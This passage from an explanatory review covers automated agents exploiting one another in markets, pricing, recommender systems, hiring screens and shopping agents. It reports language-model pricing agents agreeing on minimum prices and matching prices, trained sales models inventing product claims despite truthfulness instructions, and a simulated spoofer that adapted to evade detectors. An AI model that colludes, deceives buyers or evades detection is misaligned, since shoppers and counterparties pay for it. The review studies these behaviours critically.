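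*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) studies one way an agent could profit from its own effect on prices. Ordinarily, a trader who buys and then sells the same shares should lose a little, because buying raises the price and selling lowers it. But the trader can profit if a large order moves the price less per share than a small one. Suppose an order for 25 shares moves the price by 5 cents and one for 400 shares moves it by only 20 cents. An agent makes 16 purchases of 25 shares, starting from $10.00 and paying the new price each time. This raises the price to $10.80, and the agent pays an average of $10.425 per share. It then sells all 400 shares in one order at $10.60 and makes $70.

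An agent whose job is to buy or sell a large holding at low cost could find this loop just by following its reward. The paper warns that it may do so even where the behaviour is unrealistic. In that case the agent has found a flaw in the simulator's prices, and the same trades would lose money in a real market.

Other experiments involve misleading signals. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes work by Shearer and others in which an agent trained to maximise profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, a published figure that traders rely on to judge the market. It also describes a study by Wang and Wellman of spoofing, the use of fake orders that Sarao admitted to. Their simulated spoofer evaded a series of improved detectors by adapting to them, but the changes made its fake orders less effective at misleading others. Because the spoofer was designed to spoof,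 the study shows that a learning system can refine a known trick, but not that it would discover one unprompted.

*Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) trains three types of trader, a herd-follower, a manipulator and a rational agent, and then looks for traces of each in real cryptocurrency data. Market stress was rare but persistent in periods that resembled the manipulator's trading, and frequent but mild in those that resembled herd-following. However, the manipulator behaved as its objective required, and a resemblance in market prices doesn't show that a learning agent made the trades.

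### Language-model traders

Language models bring existing habits to trading. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) had language-model agents trade in a simulated market and found that they followed many of the same rules of thumb as human investors and produced price bubbles. The agents also consistently acted on their stated beliefs, which human investors often fail to do, so mistaken beliefs directly affected their orders.

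The researchers could read the agents' reasoning, and when they changed the agents' instructions, both the agents' habits and the stability of the market changed. If one of those habits is to buy whatever has recently gone up, the speculators in the Wharton model could exploit such agents, and nobody would have to add trend followers to the market by hand. This is a conjecture, because neither study put the two kinds of agent together.

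Project Logos is a study of how language-model agents behave in a simulated financial market. The Bank of England is working on it with Germany's Bundesbank and the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements, an institution that serves central banks, to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden described the project in a speech but gave no results. A study of herding may also miss exploitation, because agents can exploit each other while trading in opposite directions. To find exploitation, the researchers would have to track which agents profit from other agents' mistakes.

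### When many traders share a model

A weakness matters more when many agents have it. Suppose each agent's estimate of a share's value is typically wrong by $1. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel out when the agents trade together. If the agents share a model or its training data, the errors are correlated and cancel only in part. For N agents whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average estimate is:

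√(ρ + (1 − ρ) / N) dollars

| Number of agents | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Correlated errors (ρ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 100 | $0.10 | $0.55 |
| 10,000 | $0.01 | $0.55 |

When agents' errors are correlated, going from 100 agents to 10,000 makes almost no difference. The Bank of England worries about such errors when firms buy models from a few suppliers, download free ones, or use the same data. In November 2026 Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised the same concern about traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). The Bank notes that AI could also make investment managers' trades less alike, if they use it to tailor portfolios to each client.

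Correlated errors are enough to cause herding, even if nobody profits from it, but they also make exploitation more rewarding. In the trend-following example, the speculators can sell only as many shares at $105 as the trend followers will buy, so their profit grows with the number of investors who follow trends. The adversary trained against KataGo rarely beat Go programs that were built separately, but copies of one trading model could share nearly all their weaknesses, except where firms had given them different instructions or data.

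Agents can also act alike for reasons unrelated to their model. Suppose thousands of AI wealth managers use different models but must all sell a client's shares once the client has lost 10%. After a 10% fall they sell together, the price drops further, and clients who had bought later reach their own limits. A shared model does the most damage when every copy makes the same mistake, such as treating a fake announcement as real. In an ordinary sell-off, the shared selling rule may matter more than the model.

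That rule is a weakness because an agent that can move the price might learn to sell a little more after a fall of 9%, wait for the wealth managers to sell, and then buy the shares back cheaply. Such an agent would fit the Bank's 2025 description of a model that has learned to profit from stress and helps to cause it. Varying the point at which the wealth managers sell would make this harder, but giving each of them a different model would not prevent it.

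## What do pricing bots do to each other?

Trading firms still rarely let a learning agent choose its own trades, but online shops have let software set their prices for well over a decade. These pricing bots usually adjust their prices in response to competitors' prices. Anyone can record the posted prices, so outsiders can sometimes work out a bot's rule without seeing its code.

### The $23 million book about flies

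In 2011 a biologist went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book from 1992. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones at more than $1.7 million each. Eisen, whose laboratory wanted the book, followed the prices of the new copies until the pattern was clear (*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, 2011).

Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each round therefore multiplied the price by:

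0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

A price that grows by 27% a day doubles about every three days, so it would take about 51 days to rise from $135 to more than $23 million. The price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.27 times as much. UPI (2011) reported that Eisen thought an Amazon employee had probably noticed the prices and corrected them by hand.

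Each rule made some sense by itself. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy. Its many good reviews could attract a buyer, and it could then buy the book from profnath and keep the difference. But the product of the two multipliers was more than 1, and neither bot had a check for absurd prices.

This was a feedback loop in which each bot reacted to the other's price and the error grew. There is no sign that anyone bought the book at these prices, so neither seller took anything from the other, and both probably missed the chance to sell a new copy at a normal price. The multipliers stayed the same throughout, so the bots don't seem to have learned from the results.

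Someone could still have exploited the bots deliberately. Eisen writes that he and the people he talked to started thinking about how to profit from prices they could predict so exactly. If bordeebook really had no copy, for instance, profnath's owner could have ordered one from it for $135, raised profnath's price to $500, and waited for bordeebook to buy profnath's copy or cancel the order.

### How a fast bot gains from a slow one

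The two booksellers changed their prices about once a day. Large retailers differ much more in how quickly they can react. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, recorded hourly prices for allergy medicines at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens from April 2018 to October 2019. They don't reveal which retailer is which:

| Retailer | When it changes prices | Average price for the same product, compared with A |
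|---|---|---|
| A | At any hour | – |
| B | At any hour | 6.6% higher |
| C | Daily, in the early morning | 9.6% higher |
| D | Weekly, early on Sunday | 28% higher |
| E | Weekly, early on Sunday | 33% higher |

The fast retailers seem to respond to the slow ones' price changes. When D changed a product's price on a Sunday, A changed its own price for that product about 0.8 more times over the next three days than it otherwise would have, an increase of 13%. B made about 0.3 more changes, an increase of 34%. Small sellers can buy fast repricing software too. In a letter to the UK's competition regulator, MacKay and Brown mention software that reacts to competitors within 90 seconds for $249 a month, or hourly for $79.

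Brown and MacKay use a simple model to show what speed is worth. Two shops with no costs sell similar products, and each shop's sales are:

sales = 1 − own price + rival's price

One shop sets its price at the start of each week. The other may be able to change its price during the week, after seeing what the first shop charges.

| Fast shop's ability to respond | Slow shop's price | Fast shop's price | Slow shop's profit | Fast shop's profit |
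|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal speeds) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Once, halfway through the week | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| Almost immediately | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.56 |

The fast shop's best price is always halfway between 1 and the slow shop's price. If the slow shop charges 1.50, the fast shop charges 1.25 and makes more of the sales. The slow shop has less reason to cut its price, because it would win customers only until the fast shop's bot reacted.

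The fast bot gains from its rival's slowness without exploiting it, because the slow shop also earns more than it would if they were equally fast, and customers pay for both gains. Brown and MacKay don't call this collusion, since each shop does what is best for itself and neither punishes the other for cutting prices. They also find that a shop may prefer to be slow if its rival is fast. In the version with one midweek change, a shop with a slow rival would give up as much as 21% of its profit to become fast, but if both shops were fast, one of them would give up as much as 8% to become slow.

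If a shop sets a price much too high on Sunday and can't correct it for a week, a faster rival's bot can exploit the mistake by raising its own price while still winning many of the customers.

Brown and MacKay fitted a larger version of the model to the five retailers. In their simulation, average prices were 5% higher than they would be if all five set prices at the same time. Profits were 10% higher, and consumer surplus, the benefit shoppers get beyond what they pay, was 4% lower. Differences in speed may not explain all of the price gaps in the table. For example, customers of the slower retailers may care less about price. Brown and MacKay did find that shipping and distribution costs were not a main cause.

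### Project Nessie

Amazon is accused of using other shops' bots to raise prices. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, sued the company in September 2023. A fuller version of the complaint, made public that November, describes Project Nessie, an algorithm that Amazon allegedly used on many thousands of its own products (FTC, 2023).

According to the complaint, Amazon's early experiments showed that other online stores' algorithms often followed when it raised a price. Amazon then built Nessie to predict, for each product, how likely the store with the lowest price was to follow an increase. Nessie raised prices where this was most likely, and if the other store followed, Amazon kept the higher price.

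Other stores often took a while to react, and Amazon could be more expensive than them until they did. The FTC says Amazon accepted this risk if competitors followed at least 20% of the time. At exactly 20%, four increases fail for every one that succeeds, so a success has to bring in at least four times what a failure costs. This is plausible if Amazon could reverse a failed increase quickly and keep a successful one for much longer.

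According to the complaint, Nessie set the prices of more than 8 million items sold in April 2018, for which customers paid almost $194 million. The FTC cites Amazon's calculation that Nessie brought in over $1 billion in extra profit from 2016 to 2018, even though the company sold fewer items. It also alleges that Amazon switched Nessie off for the holiday season and for Prime Day, its annual sale, when the media paid more attention to its prices. Amazon paused Nessie again in 2019, and in January 2022 a senior executive allegedly asked about turning on "our old friend Nessie".

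Amazon says the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" Nessie. According to Insurance Journal (2023), an Amazon spokesman said the tool was meant to stop price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low, and that the company had stopped using it several years earlier. GeekWire quotes an account in which former employees described how price matching kept prices low. When Target held a sale, Amazon and other competitors matched its price, and they kept the low price after the sale ended because they were still matching each other.

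That would be a feedback loop like the one between the booksellers, except that it kept prices low. Raising one price to see whether the others follow is a reasonable way out. The FTC counters that Nessie raised prices on products Amazon was already selling at a profit. Both accounts could be partly true if Amazon built the tool to escape low prices and then found that it could also raise ordinary ones.

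No court has decided yet. Judge John Chun allowed the FTC's case to proceed in 2024 but dismissed some of the states' claims (Fortune, 2024). The law firm BCLP notes that the complaint treats Nessie as a separate violation from the alleged monopolies. Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*, reports that both sides made their last major pretrial filings on 25 November 2026, with replies due on 23 December, and that Chun will hear the case without a jury from 29 March 2027. That date may still move, because Amazon and the FTC disagree over whether to delay the trial (Law360, *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*).

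If the FTC is right, Amazon's staff found a pattern in how other companies' bots behaved and intentionally built Nessie to profit from it. Amazon says the tool had a different purpose, but its staff still designed it around how rivals' bots would react.

The other stores also may not have lost anything. Before they followed an Amazon price increase, they had the lower price and probably made extra sales, and afterwards they charged more. The FTC says shoppers overpaid, both at Amazon and elsewhere. This resembles collusion more than exploitation, although the other stores may not have known that Amazon was steering them.

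A learning bot could arrive at the same strategy without anyone intending it. Suppose a shop tells its bot to maximise profit and lets it try small price increases. If competitors' bots match an increase, profit rises and the bot repeats it, but if they don't, the shop loses sales and the bot stops. After a few months, the bot would be raising prices mainly on products also sold by shops whose bots match its increases, and its owner might know only that profits had improved.

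### How learning bots reach high prices together

In a well-known set of simulations, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let pricing bots learn against each other. The bots used Q-learning, the same trial-and-error method as the simulated speculators in the Wharton study. In the basic version, two bots sold competing products and could each choose from 15 prices. Before each choice, a bot saw only the prices that both had charged in the previous round. The researchers measured the outcome with this formula:

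profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0% means full competition, and 100% means the bots earn as much as a single company that owned both products. In most settings the bots reached between 70% and 90%. With three bots the gain was 64%, and with four it was 56%. The bots could not communicate and were not instructed to cooperate.

To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one bot to cut its price for a single round. The other bot cut its price in response, and then both gradually returned to the old level. The first bot usually earned less profit than if it had kept its price high. Each bot had therefore learned to punish the other for undercutting, much as the simulated speculators did when there was little noise.

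But learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, which is far too slow for a shop that changes its prices once a day. The bots also trained in a market where demand, costs and competitors stayed the same.

German petrol stations, which have to report every price change to the authorities, provide evidence from a real market. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, didn't know which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often and how quickly a station adjusted its prices. In this version of their study, stations with competitors nearby raised their margins by 9% after adopting the software, while stations without competitors did not. Where two stations competed only with each other, margins rose by 28% if both adopted it but didn't change if only one did.

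Margins began to rise about a year after both stations had adopted the software. If the software had come with a rule for keeping prices high, margins should have risen sooner, so the delay suggests that the bots learned to do this. Brown and MacKay offer another possible explanation. When two sellers commit to rules that respond to each other's prices, high prices can be stable even if neither rule involves learning or punishment. Price data alone may not be enough to distinguish these explanations.

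### Are the bots colluding or just learning badly?

High prices in simulations may also come from what Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity" in trading algorithms. After a few unlucky results with low prices, a pricing bot may stop trying them and keep its price high without having learned to punish rivals.

Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, argue that imperfect exploration can explain high prices that look like collusion. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing*, found that prices depend on what a bot learns from each round. Prices ended up well above the competitive level when a bot updated only its estimate for the price it had charged, but close to competitive when it also worked out what its other prices would have earned and updated those estimates too.

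When Calvano and colleagues forced price cuts, their bots reacted and then returned to high prices, which is good evidence that they weren't just stuck there. Other bots may charge similar prices only because they are stuck. Customers pay too much either way, but a newcomer can exploit a stuck bot much more easily.

Brown and MacKay's model can show the difference. If its two shops cooperated fully, each would charge 1.50 and earn 1.50. Now suppose a new company takes over one of them and installs its own bot. What it can earn depends on the rule that the other bot follows:

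| Other bot's rule | Newcomer's best price | Newcomer's profit | Other bot's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always charge 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.13 |
| Charge 1 plus a third of the newcomer's price | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The newcomer gains by undercutting a bot that always charges 1.50, and that bot loses a quarter of its profit. A learning newcomer would find this easily, since a lower price immediately earns more. If the other bot uses the second rule, from Brown and MacKay, it responds to a price of 1.25 by dropping its own to about 1.42. The newcomer then earns only 1.46, so it has no reason to undercut.

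The bot that gets undercut still earns more than the 1.00 it would make under full competition. It is exploited only in the sense that a better rule would have earned it more. Customers benefit from the exploitation because one shop now charges less.

Bots that have learned to punish may also be vulnerable if they trained against only one opponent. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn trained bots until they colluded, then tested them against opponents they had not trained with. The collusion consistently broke down and the bots charged competitive prices. Their strategies were fitted too closely to their training partners, so an unfamiliar opponent could disrupt them without being designed to.

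### Language models that set prices

Language models have already learned from their training text that price wars are expensive, so they don't need hundreds of thousands of rounds to find out. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put agents based on GPT-4 in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, and small differences in their instructions affected how much more. Agents told to focus on long-run profit charged higher prices than those also reminded that lower prices usually bring more sales. Neither instruction mentioned collusion, so a shop could raise its prices this way without realising that the wording mattered.

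More recent models behaved similarly in a pricing game in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Three to eight agents sold goods they had bought at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which agent would cover which part of the market. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

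Anthropic then removed every way for the agents to communicate directly. The agents could still see each other's prices on a public board, and matched them to the penny. Anthropic also describes this as collusion, and relates it to the tendency of agents built on similar models to act alike.

Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an explicit agreement, because agents selling interchangeable goods would also end up at the same price if they competed fully. The wholesale price was 10, so full competition would put the price just above 10. If the agents all charged 14 instead, they would be colluding. Anthropic doesn't report the prices or how many times it ran the game, so the size of the effect is unknown.

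The agents that matched prices also had very similar opponents. If they keep prices high because they all reason the same way, a shop with a different kind of bot could undercut them. But unlike a bot that has stopped learning, a language model that notices the newcomer can start a price war in the next round or propose a minimum price to it.

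## What happens between ranking systems and the automated systems they rank?

A pricing bot can undercut every rival and still sell nothing if shoppers never see its listing. On most large platforms, a ranking system determines what users see by ordering search results, choosing the next video or filling a playlist. Software now produces much of what these systems rank, and language models have begun to do some of the ranking.

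### How a recommender shapes the data it learns from

A recommender is a ranking system that picks items for each user. It can't measure whether someone was glad to have watched a video, so it relies on proxies such as clicks and viewing time. It learns to predict these from past records and shows the videos with the highest predictions. People can click only on what they see, so the videos it shows also affect the records it learns from next.

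Suppose two videos, A and B, are equally good, and 10% of the people who see either one click on it. On the first day the recommender shows each video 1,000 times, and by luck A gets 110 clicks and B gets 90. After that, it divides 2,000 showings a day between them in proportion to the square of each video's total clicks. Squaring the totals gives the leader extra prominence, much as the top spot on a page does.

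| Day | A's clicks so far | B's clicks so far | A's share of that day's showings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 110 | 90 | 60% |
| 3 | 230 | 170 | 65% |
| 5 | 497 | 303 | 73% |
| 10 | 1,287 | 513 | 86% |

Dividing clicks by showings would reveal the mistake, because the two rates are 10.1% and 9.8% by day 10. If the recommender allotted showings in proportion to clicks, A's share would stay at about 55%.

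Real recommenders use more information than this, but the simulations reviewed in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) also found that popular items gained popularity and unpopular ones lost it. Testing can hide the problem because developers often test a new recommender on records that the old one helped to produce. *Recommender Systems* (2023) explains that this favours whatever the old one already recommended. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) finds that the loop also makes users behave more alike, and that the users it serves worst tend to be those whose behaviour has converged most.

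None of this requires exploitation. A's maker benefits from the recommender's error, but only by luck.

### How producers find a ranker's mistakes

Suppose a program makes 200 cooking videos a day, varying the title, the length and the moment when the finished dish appears. Its owner has set it to make more of whatever gets the most views. Some videos show the dish after 30 seconds, and viewers leave satisfied, while others show it only after four minutes, and many viewers wait. If the recommender treats viewing time as a sign of satisfaction, it will promote the slow videos, and after a few rounds the program will make little else.

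The program kept whatever worked, as the shop did when it tried out twelve selling agents, and so found a gap between what the recommender measures and what viewers want. Whether this is exploitation depends on how much the recommender's error harms the platform, which may earn more from advertising this month but lose viewers next year.

Engagement seems to be a poor guide to quality. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports that low-credibility accounts got more interactions per post, relative to follower count, than credible accounts on every platform studied except LinkedIn. A ranker that learned only from interactions would therefore tend to promote the low-credibility accounts. But the gap may partly result from ranking that already favours these accounts, so it doesn't show how much of their success comes from readers'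 tastes.

### Machine-made video and music

In 2025 Kapwing, a company that makes AI video tools, examined 15,000 of YouTube's most popular channels. It found 278 that published nothing but "AI slop". Together they had 63 billion views and estimated revenue of about $117 million a year, according to RTTNews. Kapwing also opened a new YouTube account, and 104 of the first 500 videos YouTube recommended to it were slop.

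These channels found an audience, but the figures don't show that the recommender favoured them. Showing that would also require knowing how much of the video available to recommend was slop, and testing more than one account. Kapwing's definition of slop, quoted in The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop*, also includes intent, since it covers careless, low-quality content made "to farm views and subscribers or influence political opinions". YouTube does regard slop as a problem, and in January 2026 its chief executive promised to combat it by building on the company's systems for detecting spam and clickbait, Search Engine Journal reports.

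Deezer, a French music streaming service, received about 10,000 AI-generated tracks a day in early 2025 and almost 75,000 a day by April 2026, when they made up 44% of all uploads, according to We Rave You's *Deezer says 44% of its daily uploads are now AI-generated* (2026). These tracks account for only 1 to 3% of listening. Deezer leaves them out of its recommendations and classes 85% of their streams as fraudulent, which usually means that bots played them.

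The bots' owners run them to collect royalties. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains that Spotify, Apple Music and several other services pay musicians according to their share of all streams. These payment systems mistakenly count bots as listeners, so if a service has $1 million to share out and bots account for 1% of streams, the bots' owners collect $10,000 that would otherwise have gone to other musicians. Deezer withholds royalties on the fraudulent streams it detects.

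In streaming fraud, machines exploit other machines, but people set it up on purpose. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, describes companies that promote bot streams to musicians as a way to grow their brand. Most of the fraud doesn't involve AI-generated music. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* reports that 8% of all streams on Deezer were fraudulent in 2025. If AI tracks get at most 3% of streams and 85% of those are fraudulent, they account for no more than about a third of the fraudulent streams.

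### Language models that prefer machine-written text

A language model that compares products or job applicants is also a ranking system, and it may have preferences that its users don't share. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave five models pairs of texts about the same item, one by a person and one by a language model. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each model saw every pair in both orders, and a small group of people judged some of the same pairs. The table shows how often each group chose the item with the text by GPT-4:

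| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% |
| Paper abstracts | 61% | 78% |
| Film summaries | 58% | 70% |

There were only 13 human judges, so the human figures are rough. The gap was smaller for some other texts and disappeared for film summaries written by the older GPT-3.5.

The models don't seem to have favoured their own writing in particular. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the data to check whether each model preferred its own texts more than expected, given how popular those texts were and how much that model liked machine-written text in general. The difference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The analysis would almost certainly have detected a real difference of 5 points. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but the calculation uses public data. If models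 share a taste, a seller who learns what one model prefers also learns something about what the others prefer.

Neither study shows that the preference harms buyers, because the two texts in each pair described the same item. It harms a buyer when a well-written description outweighs a real difference in quality or price.

### When a model screens job applicants

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested models' preference for their own writing on 2,245 CVs that people wrote before language models were widely used. They had models write a new summary for each CV from the rest of its contents, then asked each model to choose between its own summary and the original. After adjusting for measures of writing quality, they found a bias of 67 to 82% in the larger models. The bias is the model's chance of choosing its own summary minus its chance of choosing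 the person's, so at 82% it would choose its own about 91% of the time and the person's 9%.

In a simulated shortlist, five candidates each appeared twice, once with a summary written by the screening model and once with a summary it had not written. These ten versions competed for four interview places. Those with the screening model's summaries were 23 to 60% more likely to get a place, depending on the occupation.

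Xu and colleagues call this self-preference, but a comparison with human writing can't distinguish a model's preference for its own text from a preference for machine-written text in general. Their tests of one model against another gave weaker and mixed results. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, by 12 and 15.5 percentage points, while GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own. When the researchers used human judgments of quality instead of statistical adjustments, none of the three models showed a significant preference for its own writing over another model's.

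*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when every applicant uses a model. For each of ten jobs, eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates, and nine of those models scored the letters. The scorers broadly agreed on which models wrote the best letters, and letters from small models that run on a laptop scored lowest. The differences were much smaller when the scorers also saw the CV.

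To measure the effect on hiring, Pagan and colleagues ranked the candidates by CV alone, then gave the top 25 candidates letters written by one model and the bottom 25 letters written by another. In the worst pairing of models, the choice of model pushed an average of 1.8 additional strong candidates out of the top 25. About two dropped out even when everyone used the same model, so the effect roughly doubled the turnover. The matches between candidates and jobs were artificial, since none of the candidates had applied for the jobs.

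The scorers most strongly preferred letters that closely matched the wording and content of the job advertisement. Measurable features of this kind explained nearly all the differences between the writing models, and someone could learn to target this proxy. If a service tried different letter styles and kept those that won interviews, its letters would probably match the advertisement more and more closely, whether or not its clients were suited to the job.

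Even without such a service, an applicant can benefit from a screener's bias by accident. Applicants usually want a better letter and don't know which model will read it. If a stronger candidate loses a place because of the bias, the employer is worse off, even though nobody tried to exploit the bias and neither model adapted to the other.

### What shopping agents buy

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges, and had three models choose what to buy. For a product that a model would normally pick 10% of the time, their estimates are:

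| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to choose it. All three models preferred the top row but differed on columns. Telling them to ignore position made little difference, and the biases remained when the models received a plain list of data instead of a web page. But the biases could change with an update. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had favoured the bottom row.

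Some choices were plainly mistakes. When the products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper one about 9% of the time.

The researchers then gave a model acting for one seller the product's details and every competitor's market share, and asked it to rewrite the description to appeal to the buying agent without inventing features. They compared sales over 200 trials before and after. One rewrite raised market share by an average of 2.7 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4 was the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Market share did not change significantly in three-quarters of the combinations of product and buyer, while the largest gain was 23.6 points, for a phone cover sold to Gemini.

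The seller's agent was told to appeal to the buyer's agent, so its gains were intentional, and a clearer description may have helped the buyer. A product's position on the page could lead to exploitation that nobody intends. Allouah and colleagues estimate that, with Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 as the buyer, a product in the top row could cost about twice as much as it would in the bottom row and sell equally well. A pricing bot that learns from sales could discover this by raising the price of a top-row product in small steps and seeing sales hold up. The buying agents' owners would then pay extra because of the product's position. The researchers didn't test this, and their estimate extrapolates from smaller price changes.

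### Moloch's Bargain

A seller's agent that learns from a buyer's choices may also learn to mislead. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to sell products, campaign for election candidates and write social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini chose between them while playing 20 different people. They then trained the model on the message that most of the simulated people preferred. The results below are for a second method, which also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. The win rate is against the untrained model, so 50% would mean no improvement. GPT-4o checked the messages for false claims.

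| Task | Model | Win rate | Messages with false or misleading claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |

In one sales pitch, a trained model wrote that a watch case was made of soft silicone, although silicone appeared nowhere in the product details. The models had instructions to stay truthful, and nobody rewarded claims for being false.

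The paper reports these changes as relative increases, which makes some of them sound larger. Qwen's false claims on social media rose by 189%, but from a low starting point. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose by 14%, or about 3 more in every 1,000. Even if each extra misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would account for only about a twentieth of the improvement in Llama's win rate. Most of the improvement probably came from a more appealing style.

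The simulated audience predicted fairly well what persuades people. When human participants compared product descriptions by the trained and untrained Llama, they chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated result. But this test covered only sales and didn't measure whether people were deceived.

The simulation is a weaker guide to how much a model gains by lying. Its customers saw only the two messages, so they couldn't check the claim about silicone, return the watch case or leave a bad review. The results also depended on how the researchers described the audience. When they replaced short biographies with facts such as age and income, the models still became more persuasive and made more misleading sales claims, but election disinformation did not increase on average.

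El and Zou argue that the simulation becomes more realistic as people hand their shopping to agents, because the real customer is then a language model too. This argument is fair for an agent that reads two descriptions and picks one, but an agent that looks up reviews or remembers which sellers misled it would be harder to deceive.

### Where field evidence is missing

In the documented cases on real platforms, people mostly meant to profit from the ranking or payment system. They chose to mass-produce videos or run bots that play songs, though they may not have planned the particular tricks that worked. Experiments with language models show biases that an agent could exploit unintentionally. But these experiments used mock shops and simulated hiring rounds, and newer versions of the models have since been released.

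The closest field evidence on hiring comes from the job site Freelancer.com. Pagan and colleagues cite a study by Galdin and Silbert, which found that widespread use of AI made written applications there less informative, and that employers hired highly able workers 19% less often as a result. This shows harm from machine-written text, but it doesn't show an automated writer beating an automated screener.

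To show that, researchers would need records of how a producer's system changed over time, matched with the ranker's scores and with how much the ranker's errors harmed its owner. Platforms hold much of this data and rarely share it. In January 2026, Science Feedback requested data under the European Union's Digital Services Act to compare how platforms pay accounts that spread misinformation, but it had received no response by the time it published its results.

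## What do language-model agents do to each other?

A model that ranks products or job applicants mostly reads what another system has written and picks from it. Language-model agents that deal with each other directly can also haggle, make promises and lie, and on a shared computer they can interfere with each other's work. Nearly all the evidence comes from experiments in 2025 and 2026, many run by the companies that make the models.

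### A market where Claude bought and sold

In December 2025, 69 employees at Anthropic's San Francisco office let AI agents trade their belongings. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each person had a budget of $100. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on the company's messaging platform, and their owners couldn't step in.

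The market ran four times in parallel, with the same people. In two runs, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The participants didn't know about the different models. The only real run was an all-Opus one. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then met to exchange the goods.

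Anthropic estimated what difference the model made, comparing prices for the same item across runs:

| | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Selling an item | $2.68 more |
| Buying an item | $2.45 less |
| Deals completed | About 2 more per person |

These differences are large, given that the median price was $12 and the average was about $20. Together they imply that an item would cost about $5 more if Opus sold it to Haiku than if Haiku sold it to Opus. The same seller sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 when Opus handled the sale and $38 when Haiku did. The estimated differences may be somewhat too high, because they are based only on completed deals and Opus may also have been better at finding good trading partners.

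The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of each deal on a seven-point scale, where 4 was fair to both sides and each end was unfair to one side. Haiku's deals averaged 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. If people had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

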